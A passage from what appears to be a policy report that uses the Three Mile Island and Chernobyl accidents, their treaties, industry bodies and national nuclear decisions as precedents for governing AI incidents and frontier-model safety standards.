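American plants ran better. In the 1970s they produced between 50 and 60 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at constant full power. A decade later the figure was 70 per cent. Walker also reports large improvements after the mid-1980s in emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC began tracking a standard set of such indicators only around that time, so they can't show whether performance changed abruptly in 1979.

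The reforms probably made plants safer, and the record of meltdowns also suggests this, though it isn't proof on its own. Counting each reactor separately, American utilities had accumulated roughly 450 years of reactor operation by the time of the accident. They have accumulated about ten times as much since, and none of their water-cooled reactors has melted down in that time. But if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would still have had about a one-in-eleven chance of falling in the earlier period.

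They also wore off somewhat. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how regulation tightened after 1979 and then came under attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s. Late in that decade, the NRC closed its office for analysing operating experience. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February.

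### Sweden's referendum

The accident's effect abroad was strongest in Sweden, which had six working reactors and six more finished or under construction. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had resisted calls for a referendum on nuclear power. Within about a week of the accident their leader, Olof Palme, changed his mind, and Swedes voted on 23 March 1980.

All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. The first two allowed all twelve reactors to run for their working lives, then thought to be about 25 years, but no more would be built. The second also called for public ownership of major power plants. The third would have stopped the expansion and closed the six working reactors within ten years. The first option received 18.9 per cent of the vote, the second 39.1 and the third 38.7. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor.

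Sweden's phase-out therefore began with a doubling of the number of reactors to twelve, ten of which were still running at the start of 2010. The accident changed what Swedish politicians promised much more than it changed what the country built. A vote of this kind also did not require a disaster. Austrians voted in a referendum in November 1978, almost five months before Three Mile Island, not to open their only nuclear plant.

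### Did the accident end reactor building?

American utilities' reactor orders had collapsed well before the accident, though people understandably blame it because utilities ordered none in 1979 or for decades afterwards. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 reactors ordered since 1953, of which utilities cancelled 124. The figures for the years around the accident follow.

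| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 |

Walker's counts differ by a few reactors in some years but show the same collapse. Utilities cancelled 53 reactors before 1979, or 43 per cent of the total. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) made the same case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

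The biggest reason was that American demand for electricity began to grow more slowly. It had been growing at about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand in ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to around 3 per cent, at which doubling takes more than twenty. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 per cent or above until at least 1984, so they had little use for another large plant of any kind.

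High interest rates hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants, because so much of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. A dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows into a debt of about $1.80 at 6 per cent interest, but about $4 at 15 per cent. The rate that American banks charged their best customers passed 20 per cent in 1980 and 1981. The industry had also started building plants with as little as a tenth of the design finished, which led to expensive changes later. A 1978 law opened power generation to independent producers, which gave utilities cheaper ways to get new supply.

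Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They estimate that using nuclear power in place of fossil fuels could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but that figure was a 1973 forecast. Walker notes that by 1978 the Department of Energy expected at most 500, and perhaps only about 200. Much of the growth that Poberejsky and Gex count as lost had therefore disappeared from government forecasts before the accident.

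The accident still harmed the industry. The new rules raised costs and caused delays at plants already under construction, which must have contributed to some of the 71 cancellations from 1979 onwards. The accident also turned many ambivalent Americans against nuclear power, which made a later recovery harder. But utilities finished dozens of other plants, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Without the accident, the United States would probably have had more reactors in 1990, but still far fewer than 1,000.

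### Why Chernobyl changed fewer American rules

The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* credits the accident with "sweeping changes" in emergency planning, training, radiation protection and other areas. Chernobyl, which did kill people, also frightened Americans, and 78 per cent of respondents to a May 1986 poll opposed building more nuclear plants. Yet the NRC concluded in a formal review published in 1989 that its rules needed no immediate changes.

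This was defensible. The Soviet reactor could surge out of control in a way that American designs ruled out, and it had no American-style containment building. The NRC had also tightened its requirements for training and emergency plans a few years before. Chernobyl did help to close one American reactor, a plutonium producer at Hanford that, like the Soviet reactor, was filled with graphite and lacked such containment. The Department of Energy shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. But it belonged to the government, and the NRC had no authority over it.

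The number of deaths was therefore a poor guide to how American regulators would respond. Faults in American equipment and training caused the accident at Three Mile Island, and the NRC had overlooked a clear warning about both. After Chernobyl, NRC officials could reasonably say that the fault was in a foreign reactor. American officials could say much the same after an AI disaster abroad that involved a foreign company's model, even if it did far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face.

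## Chernobyl, 1986: the accident and the international rules that followed

American regulators could treat Chernobyl as a foreign accident in a foreign reactor design, but fallout had landed on European fields, so European governments could not. Within five months of the explosion, the world's governments had adopted two treaties. They agreed quickly partly because the treaties required so little. A third treaty, on reactor safety, took eight years and set no binding technical standards. Soviet engineers did more than any treaty to prevent a repeat. They announced their first changes to the reactors within six weeks, while senior officials were still blaming the operators.

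### A reactor that gained power as its water boiled

The Chernobyl plant, north of Kiev, had four reactors of a Soviet type called the RBMK. Each was a block of graphite seven metres high and almost twelve across, with nearly 1,700 vertical tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium fuel, and water flowed up them and boiled. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The water carried away the heat, but it also absorbed some neutrons. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, while the graphite went on slowing the rest. The reactor therefore gained power and boiled still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble. In an American power reactor, the water slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the chain reaction.

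Operators can control a reactor only because a small share of its neutrons, well under 1 per cent, appear seconds after an atom splits instead of at once. If something strengthens the chain reaction by less than that share, power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If it does so by more, power can multiply many times within a second. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states that losing all the water in an RBMK reactor would have weakened the chain reaction if the fuel was fresh, but strengthened it by four to five times the share of delayed neutrons if the fuel was well used. The designers accepted this because keeping fuel in the reactor for longer made the electricity cheaper.

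The control rods also had a fault. There were 211 of them, and most carried a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was raised. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water aside, and power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber got there. This hardly mattered if only a few rods were fully raised, but if nearly all of them were, an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

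### The turbine test

A nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity has to wait for its diesel generators to start. The RBMK's designers planned to run some of the cooling pumps during the wait on power from the turbine, which would keep spinning for a while. Tests at Chernobyl in 1982 and 1985 had failed because the power faded too soon. The staff arranged another for 25 April 1986, during a planned shutdown of unit 4. A Soviet commission later compiled this timetable from the plant's records.

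| Time | Event | Heat output (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start to reduce power | 3,200 at full power |
| 14:00 | Kiev's grid controller asks for a delay | About 1,600 |
| 23:10 | Operators resume the reduction | About 1,600 |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power collapses during a change of control system | From 500 to 30 |
| 01:03 | Operators steady the reactor | 200 |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight pumps start to slow | 200 |
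| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button | Not recorded |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal a rapid rise in power | Over 530 |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm signals a burst fuel tube | Not recorded |

The long spell at half power did harm because of xenon-135, a gas that results from splitting uranium and absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady full power, neutrons destroy the xenon as fast as it forms, but after a drop in power it builds up for hours. When the power collapsed at 00:28, the operators could raise it again only by pulling out more control rods, and only to 200 megawatts. The test plan called for at least 700, but they changed the plan on the spot and carried on.

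The rules required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but a calculation after the accident put the number at eight. They probably didn't know this, because the computer that worked out the figure took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. They also thought the limit was there to keep the power even across the core. They didn't realise that below the limit, boiling raised the power more strongly and the rods were positioned where their graphite could do the most damage.

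Investigators never established why somebody pressed the shutdown button. The slowing pumps had already let more water boil, which raised the reactor's power, and the descending rods probably caused the rest of the surge. Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The fuel shattered and the water around it flashed to steam. The chamber around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes, but many more burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's lid, which weighed at least 1,000 tonnes. This broke every remaining tube and jammed the rods halfway down. A second explosion a few seconds later threw hot graphite onto the neighbouring roofs.

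Firefighters put out the roof fires by five in the morning, but the core kept releasing radioactive material for about ten days. Unit 4 had no containment building like the one that had held at Three Mile Island. The Soviet commission thought nobody had done the research needed to conclude that one would have contained the release.

### What the designers already knew

Two earlier accidents had exposed weaknesses in the RBMK. On 30 November 1975 a fuel tube failed in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Experts who reviewed the design the following year seem to have suspected the reactor itself, because they recommended a faster emergency shutdown system to cope with the effect of steam, which nobody built. In 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's unit 1. The staff who ran unit 4 in 1986 had never learned what really happened at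 Leningrad.

Engineers found the fault in the control rods in 1983, while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer wrote to the other plants about it and promised to limit how many rods operators could fully raise, but he never did. The IAEA's advisers found that people widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and that the matter was apparently forgotten.

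The same thing had happened with Davis-Besse, except that the Soviet designers could have ordered every plant to act. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, also pointed out in his foreword to the 1992 report that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island. Hinton's sequence of a warning and then a disaster therefore needs qualifying, because the United States reformed after its warning and the disaster happened in another country.

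### Moscow's silence and the alarm in Sweden

Soviet officials evacuated the 45,000 people of Pripyat, three kilometres from the reactor, on the afternoon of 27 April, but told other countries nothing. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff there first suspected a leak at their own plant. Once they had ruled that out, the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening a newsreader on Soviet television read out a statement a few sentences long.

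The Soviet government released details slowly, and the May Day parade in Kiev went ahead. On 5 May the leaders of seven large Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, publicly urged it to hand over the facts, according to a legal history of the accident by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022). Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. He accused the West of exploiting it but offered wide cooperation on reporting accidents, helping victims and making plants safer.

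The delay did practical harm because other governments had to decide about milk, vegetables and children's health without knowing what had escaped or whether more was coming. It also made prompt notification of accidents their obvious first demand.

### How many people died

Two workers died from the explosions, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within about three months. Doctors eventually confirmed the illness in 134 people. Nineteen of the survivors had died by 2004, though not necessarily because of radiation, according to *Chernobyl Accident 1986* by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body.

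Thyroid cancer is the clearest harm to the wider public. Children drank milk containing iodine-131, an exposure that the authorities at Windscale had largely prevented in 1957. About 20,000 people who were under 19 in 1986 had developed the disease by 2015. The UN's scientific committee on radiation attributes roughly a quarter of these cases to the accident, with a range of 7 to 50 per cent, or 1,400 to 10,000 cases. Doctors can usually cure thyroid cancer, and 15 of the patients diagnosed by 2005 had died of it.

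Estimates of all other cancers are calculations, because nobody can distinguish the extra cases from the far larger number that would have occurred anyway. Some 6.4 million people in the contaminated districts received an average of 9 millisieverts over twenty years, less than a fifth of what they got from natural sources. Researchers usually assume that if 100 people each receive 1,000 millisieverts, about five will die of cancer as a result, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. On that basis, the districts would see about 2,900 cancer deaths from the radiation. Nobody has been able to test this assumption at such low doses, and the total also depends on which populations are included.

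An international group of experts projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people (early clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-affected areas). In 2006 a team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 the same year. The estimates vary widely even though there is little disagreement about what happened in 1986. A total in the thousands or low tens of thousands seems most likely.

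About 336,000 people also lost their homes, 116,000 of them within weeks. Hinton uses "Chernobyl" for an event that societies could recover from in perhaps a week or two, but most of the people displaced by the real one never moved back.

### Two conventions in five months

The IAEA's governing board called for two treaties on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries began work in Vienna on 21 July and agreed both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

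The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, where and when. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Because the convention needed the consent of only three states, it took effect on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties.

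The Convention on Assistance took effect the following February and requires even less. A country in trouble may request help from any other member. A member that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

Neither treaty provides penalties. If two states disagree over what one of them should have done, they are supposed to talk for up to a year, after which either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins.

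The state that had the accident also decides whether it is serious enough to report. The German lawyer Norbert Pelzer wondered in 1987 whether this wording would have required the Soviet Union to report Chernobyl. The Soviet Union would almost certainly not have had to report Kyshtym, because that plume stayed inside the country. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers of the time separately promised to report them. According to IAEA records, one delegate at the September session complained that the compromise had left the convention with "congenital flaws". California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

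The negotiations were quick because governments were frightened and embarrassed, and they picked the easiest subjects. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also credits two sets of voluntary IAEA guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985, on helping in emergencies and sharing information about radioactive releases. Experts had drawn these up after Three Mile Island, when there was too little interest in a treaty, and the negotiators in 1986 took much of the substance from them. Loose wording also helped, by letting each state judge its own duties. Carlton Stoiber, an American official who later worked on the 1994 safety convention, called such phrases "weasel words".

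The guidelines are good evidence for Kingdon's view that a crisis needs an existing proposal. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, so in 1985 it would have seemed to have failed as an international warning. But it had led to the guidelines, which allowed diplomats to finish negotiating a treaty in four weeks a year later. The log of containment failures that Hinton and Bengio proposed in October 2026 could become useful in a similar way, even if governments ignore it for now.

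According to the IAEA's record, another delegate at the September session said that engineers had learned about bridges and boilers from the ones that collapsed or exploded. But he said people had understood from the start that nuclear power was too dangerous to improve by trial and error.

### WANO and the INES scale

Electricity companies formed their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Their leaders met in Paris in October 1987 at the urging of Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state generating board, and founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989. They modeled it mainly on INPO, the American industry's inspectorate. WANO teams of engineers from other countries visit a plant, compare it with the best practice they know, and give the operator a confidential report.

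Every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO places no duties on states, and it can't fine a member or close a plant. It was still a considerable change for Soviet operators, who before 1986 had struggled to find out what had gone wrong at one another's reactors, let alone at Western ones. But at the Peach Bottom plant in the United States, criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had worked only after a regulator shut the plant, and there is no worldwide regulator to enforce WANO's criticism.

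INES, the seven-level severity scale, followed in 1990. In 1986, officials had described the same fallout in several units and with very different degrees of alarm, and the public could not tell a minor leak from a catastrophe. France and Japan had since devised their own scales, and experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drew on both. Using INES is voluntary. The country where an event happens rates it, so a government that wants to play down an accident can give it a low rating at first. The scale is meant for communicating about accidents, and no rating obliges anyone to act.

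### Eight years for a treaty on safety

A convention on reactor safety was the obvious remedy for an unsafe reactor, and people had suggested one since the 1960s. The IAEA had been writing safety codes since 1974, but they were only recommendations. Governments did not want foreigners deciding how to build and run their power stations. Blix accepted this. On 21 May 1986, less than a month after the accident, he told his board that responsibility had to stay with national governments because only they could legislate and enforce, though he thought they might accept minimum standards.

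Negotiators in 1986 had another reason to avoid discussing standards. The discussion would have turned into an argument about Soviet reactors, and the Soviet Union might then have refused to sign anything.

That obstacle went away with the Cold War. After 1989 Western governments could see how many Soviet-designed reactors stood in countries that were now their neighbours and potential partners. Members of the European Community proposed a conference in 1990, which met in September 1991. A group of experts then held seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994. Diplomats adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. The accident had made the problem plain, but it took the collapse of the Soviet Union to get governments to negotiate about it. Most of the eight years between the accident and the convention's adoption had passed before anyone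 started drafting.

Members of the convention must have nuclear safety laws and a regulator, ensure that plants have enough money and trained staff, and prepare for emergencies. They must urgently improve any existing plant that is unsafe. If they can't, they should plan to close it, though they may consider their need for electricity when choosing the date. Just before the final conference, Stoiber (1994) told American regulators in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* that the draft's obligations were "comprehensive and mandatory".

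The convention's rules are mandatory but very general. In the preamble, which appears in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), members commit to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". The convention does not specify how fast control rods must drop or whether a reactor needs a containment building. It covers only civilian power stations on land, so it would not have applied to Mayak or Windscale.

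The convention relies mainly on embarrassment for enforcement. Every three years, each member submits a report on its own plants, the other members read it and ask questions, and they all meet privately in Vienna to discuss the answers. The drafters coined the term "incentive convention" to describe it. Critics called it toothless and compared it unfavourably with the international rules for ships and aircraft.

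The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), in a study with the IAEA, is more positive, noting that three times as many delegates came to the second review meeting as to the first, and that many states now publish their reports. By March 2005 every country with a working nuclear power plant had joined. But the members present in 2005 concluded that all of them were complying, which makes it hard to tell whether the review was too easy.

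The rules on compensating victims took the longest to update. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two existing treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents, so Swedish and German farmers had little hope of collecting anything from it. Governments linked the two treaties in 1988 and later improved both. The last of those improvements took effect in January 2022, almost 36 years after the accident.

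Hinton wants countries to adopt common safety standards for frontier models. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Governments did not accept binding technical standards for reactors even after Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, and an attempt to strengthen the convention after 2011 also failed to secure them. A treaty requiring countries to report AI incidents to one another looks much more achievable, and diplomats could probably draft one in a few months.

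### From the operators to the design

When governments adopted the first two conventions, the official explanation of the accident was seriously incomplete. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov met experts in Vienna and attributed the accident to an extremely improbable series of violations by the staff. The IAEA's advisers had little independent evidence and accepted most of this account in their 1986 report, INSAG-1. INSAG-1 described how boiling raised the reactor's power, but it did not mention that the control rods could also raise it, because nobody had told the advisers.

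The Soviet emphasis on human error also suited Western nuclear companies. According to an essay in Nuclear Engineering International, industry spokesmen trying to reassure the public stressed the differences between the RBMK and their own reactors, but also endorsed the Soviet explanation.

Some Soviet specialists had disagreed from the first week. V. P. Volkov led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. On 1 May he told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core was at fault, not the operators, and on 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders as well. By the end of the month, experts at the power ministry had also blamed the control rods. But Aleksandrov, whose institute had supervised the science behind the RBMK, chaired the two meetings in June that settled the official version. In July 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director and two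 of its senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but no designer stood trial.

The truth came out as the Soviet Union became more open. Officials acknowledged the fault in the rods at a conference in 1987, and in 1991 a state commission concluded that the RBMK did not meet the country's own safety rules. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers published a revised report, INSAG-7, that gave much more weight to the design. Several supposed violations had been allowed. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, for example, and the chief engineer had properly approved switching off the emergency cooling.

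The advisers still thought it inexcusable that the operators had improvised a test on a reactor in a state nobody had planned for. INSAG-7 acknowledges that nobody knows for certain what set off the surge, and a critic in Nuclear Engineering International argued that the report was wrong about where in the core the water had begun to boil.

For six years, the public explanation came largely from organisations with a reason to blame somebody else. An AI company investigating its own model's role in a blackout would have a similar reason to blame the utility or the hackers, and a law based on its findings could easily regulate the wrong people.

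### The RBMKs that kept running

Soviet engineers acted as if they doubted the official version. Within six weeks of the accident, they announced changes to every RBMK, mostly to the design. They fixed dozens of extra absorbers in each core and raised the minimum number of control rods from 15 to 30. Later they switched to richer fuel, replaced the rods with ones that left no column of water underneath, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added 24 rods that could shut the reactor down in under two and a half seconds, and banned steady running below 700 megawatts.

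In 1992 the IAEA's advisers wrote only that they had "been told" of these measures, because they had not checked them. Later figures put the effect of losing all the water at about 0.7 of the critical share, down from four or five times that share. If those figures are right, boiling alone could no longer cause an explosion like the one in 1986. The engineers could not add a full containment building to a reactor of this size, and no RBMK has one.

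The Soviet Union never exported the RBMK, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, so the decision to close the remaining reactors lay with Moscow and later with three successor states. None of these governments hurried to close them. Fifteen RBMKs had started up before the accident, and two more started up afterwards, at Ignalina in 1987 and Smolensk in 1990. Chernobyl's other three reactors were all running again by the end of 1987.

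Ukraine shut one of them after a fire in 1991 and another later in the decade. The last ran until December 2000 because the country was short of electricity, and it closed only after years of negotiation with the governments of the large Western economies over replacement power. Lithuania closed its two in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Outsiders secured the closures in both countries by offering something valuable in return, which the Convention on Nuclear Safety cannot do.

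Russia has kept its RBMKs running until they wore out. It closed two at Leningrad and two at Kursk between 2018 and 2024, each after about 45 years of operation. At the start of 2025 seven were still in service, three at Smolensk and two each at Leningrad and Kursk. Russia planned to run the last of them well into the 2030s.

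## Chernobyl's effect on national nuclear programmes

Russia still runs reactors of the Chernobyl type. Italy, which never had one, gave up nuclear power within about four years of the accident, while France went on to start two more reactors. Governments' responses depended mainly on which parties already opposed nuclear power, whether an election was near, and how strong the protest movement was. The amount of fallout explains little of the difference. Many of the countries that changed course ended up with fewer reactors, but not necessarily safer ones.

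### Austria and Denmark decided earlier

Austria planned three nuclear plants. The conservative People's Party approved the first, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1969, according to House of Austrian History's *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*. Construction began in 1972 under the Social Democrats, but a real public debate started only in 1976, when the government was preparing to switch the plant on. The People's Party, by then in opposition, withdrew its support in 1977, according to House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

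Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a referendum on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant for November 1978. He hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no even if they supported nuclear power. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, the no side won 50.47 per cent, a majority of about 30,000 among 3.2 million voters. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election comfortably. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but the owners kept the finished plant and its 200 staff ready for years in case the decision was reversed. In March 1985, thirteen months before Chernobyl, they agreed to wind up the company. Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, for a plant that never produced electricity.

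Denmark had a stronger case for reactors than most countries because it relied heavily on Middle Eastern oil when the price shot up in 1973. Its utilities applied for licences in early 1974. A new campaign group asked for time to discuss the plans, parliament postponed licensing, and the state sponsored a public debate that ran until 1976. In 1979 and 1980, campaigners handed out 2.3 million copies of a leaflet on alternatives in a country of about five million people. Parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in March 1985. Kirchhof (2020), in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, contrasts Denmark with West Germany, where activists had less access to official institutions and so confronted them from outside.

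Neither country needed a disaster at home to make its decision, and Denmark took more than a decade. If the two had voted in 1987 instead, most people would probably now list their decisions among the effects of Chernobyl.

### Italy

Italy reversed its nuclear policy faster than any other country. In March 1986, a month before the accident, parliament adopted an energy plan that called for more nuclear capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*. But local opposition had already delayed work on two large reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and the Communists, the second-largest party and long in favour of nuclear power, had begun to waver.

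After the accident, environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and other left-wing parties campaigned for a referendum, which Italy held on 8 and 9 November 1987. About 65 per cent of the electorate voted, and about 80 per cent of those voters took the anti-nuclear side, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

Italy's referendum could only repeal existing laws, so voters were not asked directly whether to close the country's nuclear plants. Campaigners instead targeted three provisions that the industry needed. One let the government impose a site on an unwilling local council, another paid councils that accepted a plant, and the third let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. The government could have repealed all three and kept its reactors running if it had wanted to. A national energy conference earlier that year had broadly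 favoured continuing with nuclear power.

Ministers treated the vote as a verdict on nuclear power anyway. They closed the Latina plant in December 1987, gave up Montalto di Castro, and formally closed the last two plants in 1990. Giving up nuclear power was fairly easy because it supplied less than 5 per cent of Italy's electricity. Italy went on importing a good deal of electricity from France and Switzerland, much of it generated by reactors.

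### West Germany

*The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) used Chernobyl to test whether a sudden danger produces protest by itself. It counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper each from West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Average radiation doses differed somewhat between these countries, but in the first weeks nobody could tell which would suffer most, and rain left hot spots all over Europe. In parts of France, radiation reached 400 times its normal level.

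Protest surged only in West Germany. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had slightly more protests but no more protesters, and the Netherlands saw no change. Officials also responded differently. At one bridge over the Rhine, the German authorities forbade children to play on the grass, while the French authorities declared lettuces on their side harmless, though they were very similar to those on the German side.

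Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to what was already happening in each country. West Germans had been fighting a plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, that would have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the accident. They already had an organisation, a target and political allies. The French movement had shrunk since the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major French party supported nuclear power. The Dutch government had been choosing sites for two new plants, but with an election due within weeks, it postponed the decision and ordered new safety studies. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. Because the government had changed its policy before protesters could organise, the amount of protest is a poor measure of an accident's effect.

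In West Germany, the accident first caused administrative chaos. Federal advisers accepted up to 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine in a litre of milk, while the state of Hesse, where the Greens shared power, set the limit at 20. Chancellor Helmut Kohl created a federal environment ministry on 6 June 1986, less than six weeks after the explosion and nine days before a state election in Lower Saxony, where his party barely kept power. The ministry took over responsibility for reactor safety, but Kohl's government still firmly supported nuclear power. The Brokdorf reactor, near Hamburg, started up that October despite mass demonstrations.

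The Social Democrats changed more. They had promoted nuclear power in government, but many younger members turned against it in the 1970s, and the party moved further against it after losing office in 1982. It had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984. A few months after Chernobyl, its congress resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. The party also governed North Rhine-Westphalia, which refused to license a nearly finished reactor at Kalkar. The Social Democrats did not return to federal government until 1998. In 2000, fourteen years after the resolution, they and the Greens agreed a gradual phase-out with the power companies.

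In *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*, a 2016 interview with Clean Energy Wire, the historian Karena Kalmbach argues that German nuclear power was in trouble even without Chernobyl. No German utility started building a new reactor after 1982, which supports her argument. But closing working reactors goes further than not building new ones, and it was after Chernobyl that one of the two main parties committed itself to closing them.

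### Sweden, France and Britain

Sweden received some of the heaviest fallout in western Europe. In 1980 it had already allowed twelve reactors but promised to close them all by 2010. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared the radioactive caesium in each municipality's soil with how people voted. After accounting for local opinion before the accident, Mehic found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988.

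Chernobyl changed Swedish policy less than it changed votes. In 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors early, in the mid-1990s, but it dropped the plan in 1991 because of worries about jobs and electricity prices. Three Mile Island, which caused no fallout in Sweden, had led to a referendum, whereas Chernobyl did not bring forward any closures. The timing of elections helps to explain the difference. The 1979 accident happened six months before a Swedish election, and the opposition wanted to keep a divisive subject out of the campaign. Chernobyl happened only seven months after the previous election.

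France had committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil shock, and by the mid-1980s reactors produced 65 to 70 per cent of its electricity. Giving up nuclear power, as Italy did, would have been enormously expensive. France began building two more reactors, at Civaux, in 1988 and 1991, and then none until 2007. The gap is weak evidence of a Chernobyl effect, because France already had, at times, more nuclear capacity than it could use.

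After radioactive rain fell on Britain's hills, the government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms with more than four million sheep. The last restrictions did not end until 2012. But the Conservative government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B in Suffolk, in March 1987, and won a general election three months later. A public inquiry into the project had finished in 1985. The government also wanted nuclear power to make the country less dependent on coal miners, whose year-long strike it had just defeated.

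The British nuclear programme stalled in 1989 over money. The government was privatising the electricity industry, and investors would not accept the cost of running and dismantling nuclear plants. Ministers withdrew the plants from the sale and postponed the reactors planned to follow Sizewell B.

### The Soviet Union and Ukraine

Early in 1986 the Soviet leadership planned to more than double nuclear electricity generation by 1990. In the first two years after the accident, it changed the reactors much more than the plan. Then local opposition began to influence decisions. Officials abandoned a plant near Krasnodar in southern Russia in 1988, a well-advanced one in Crimea in 1989, and dozens of other projects during these years. Work on Chernobyl's fifth and sixth reactors also stopped.

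People could object because of glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness. The policy predated the accident, but the authorities first reacted with silence. GZERO Media (2026) says the cover-up shattered public faith in glasnost. That describes 1986 better than the years that followed, when journalists used their growing freedom to write about Chernobyl and embarrassment over the cover-up made it harder for officials to defend secrecy. Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. Its effect is hard to separate from those of the failing economy and his own reforms, and he had an obvious reason to blame the accident more.

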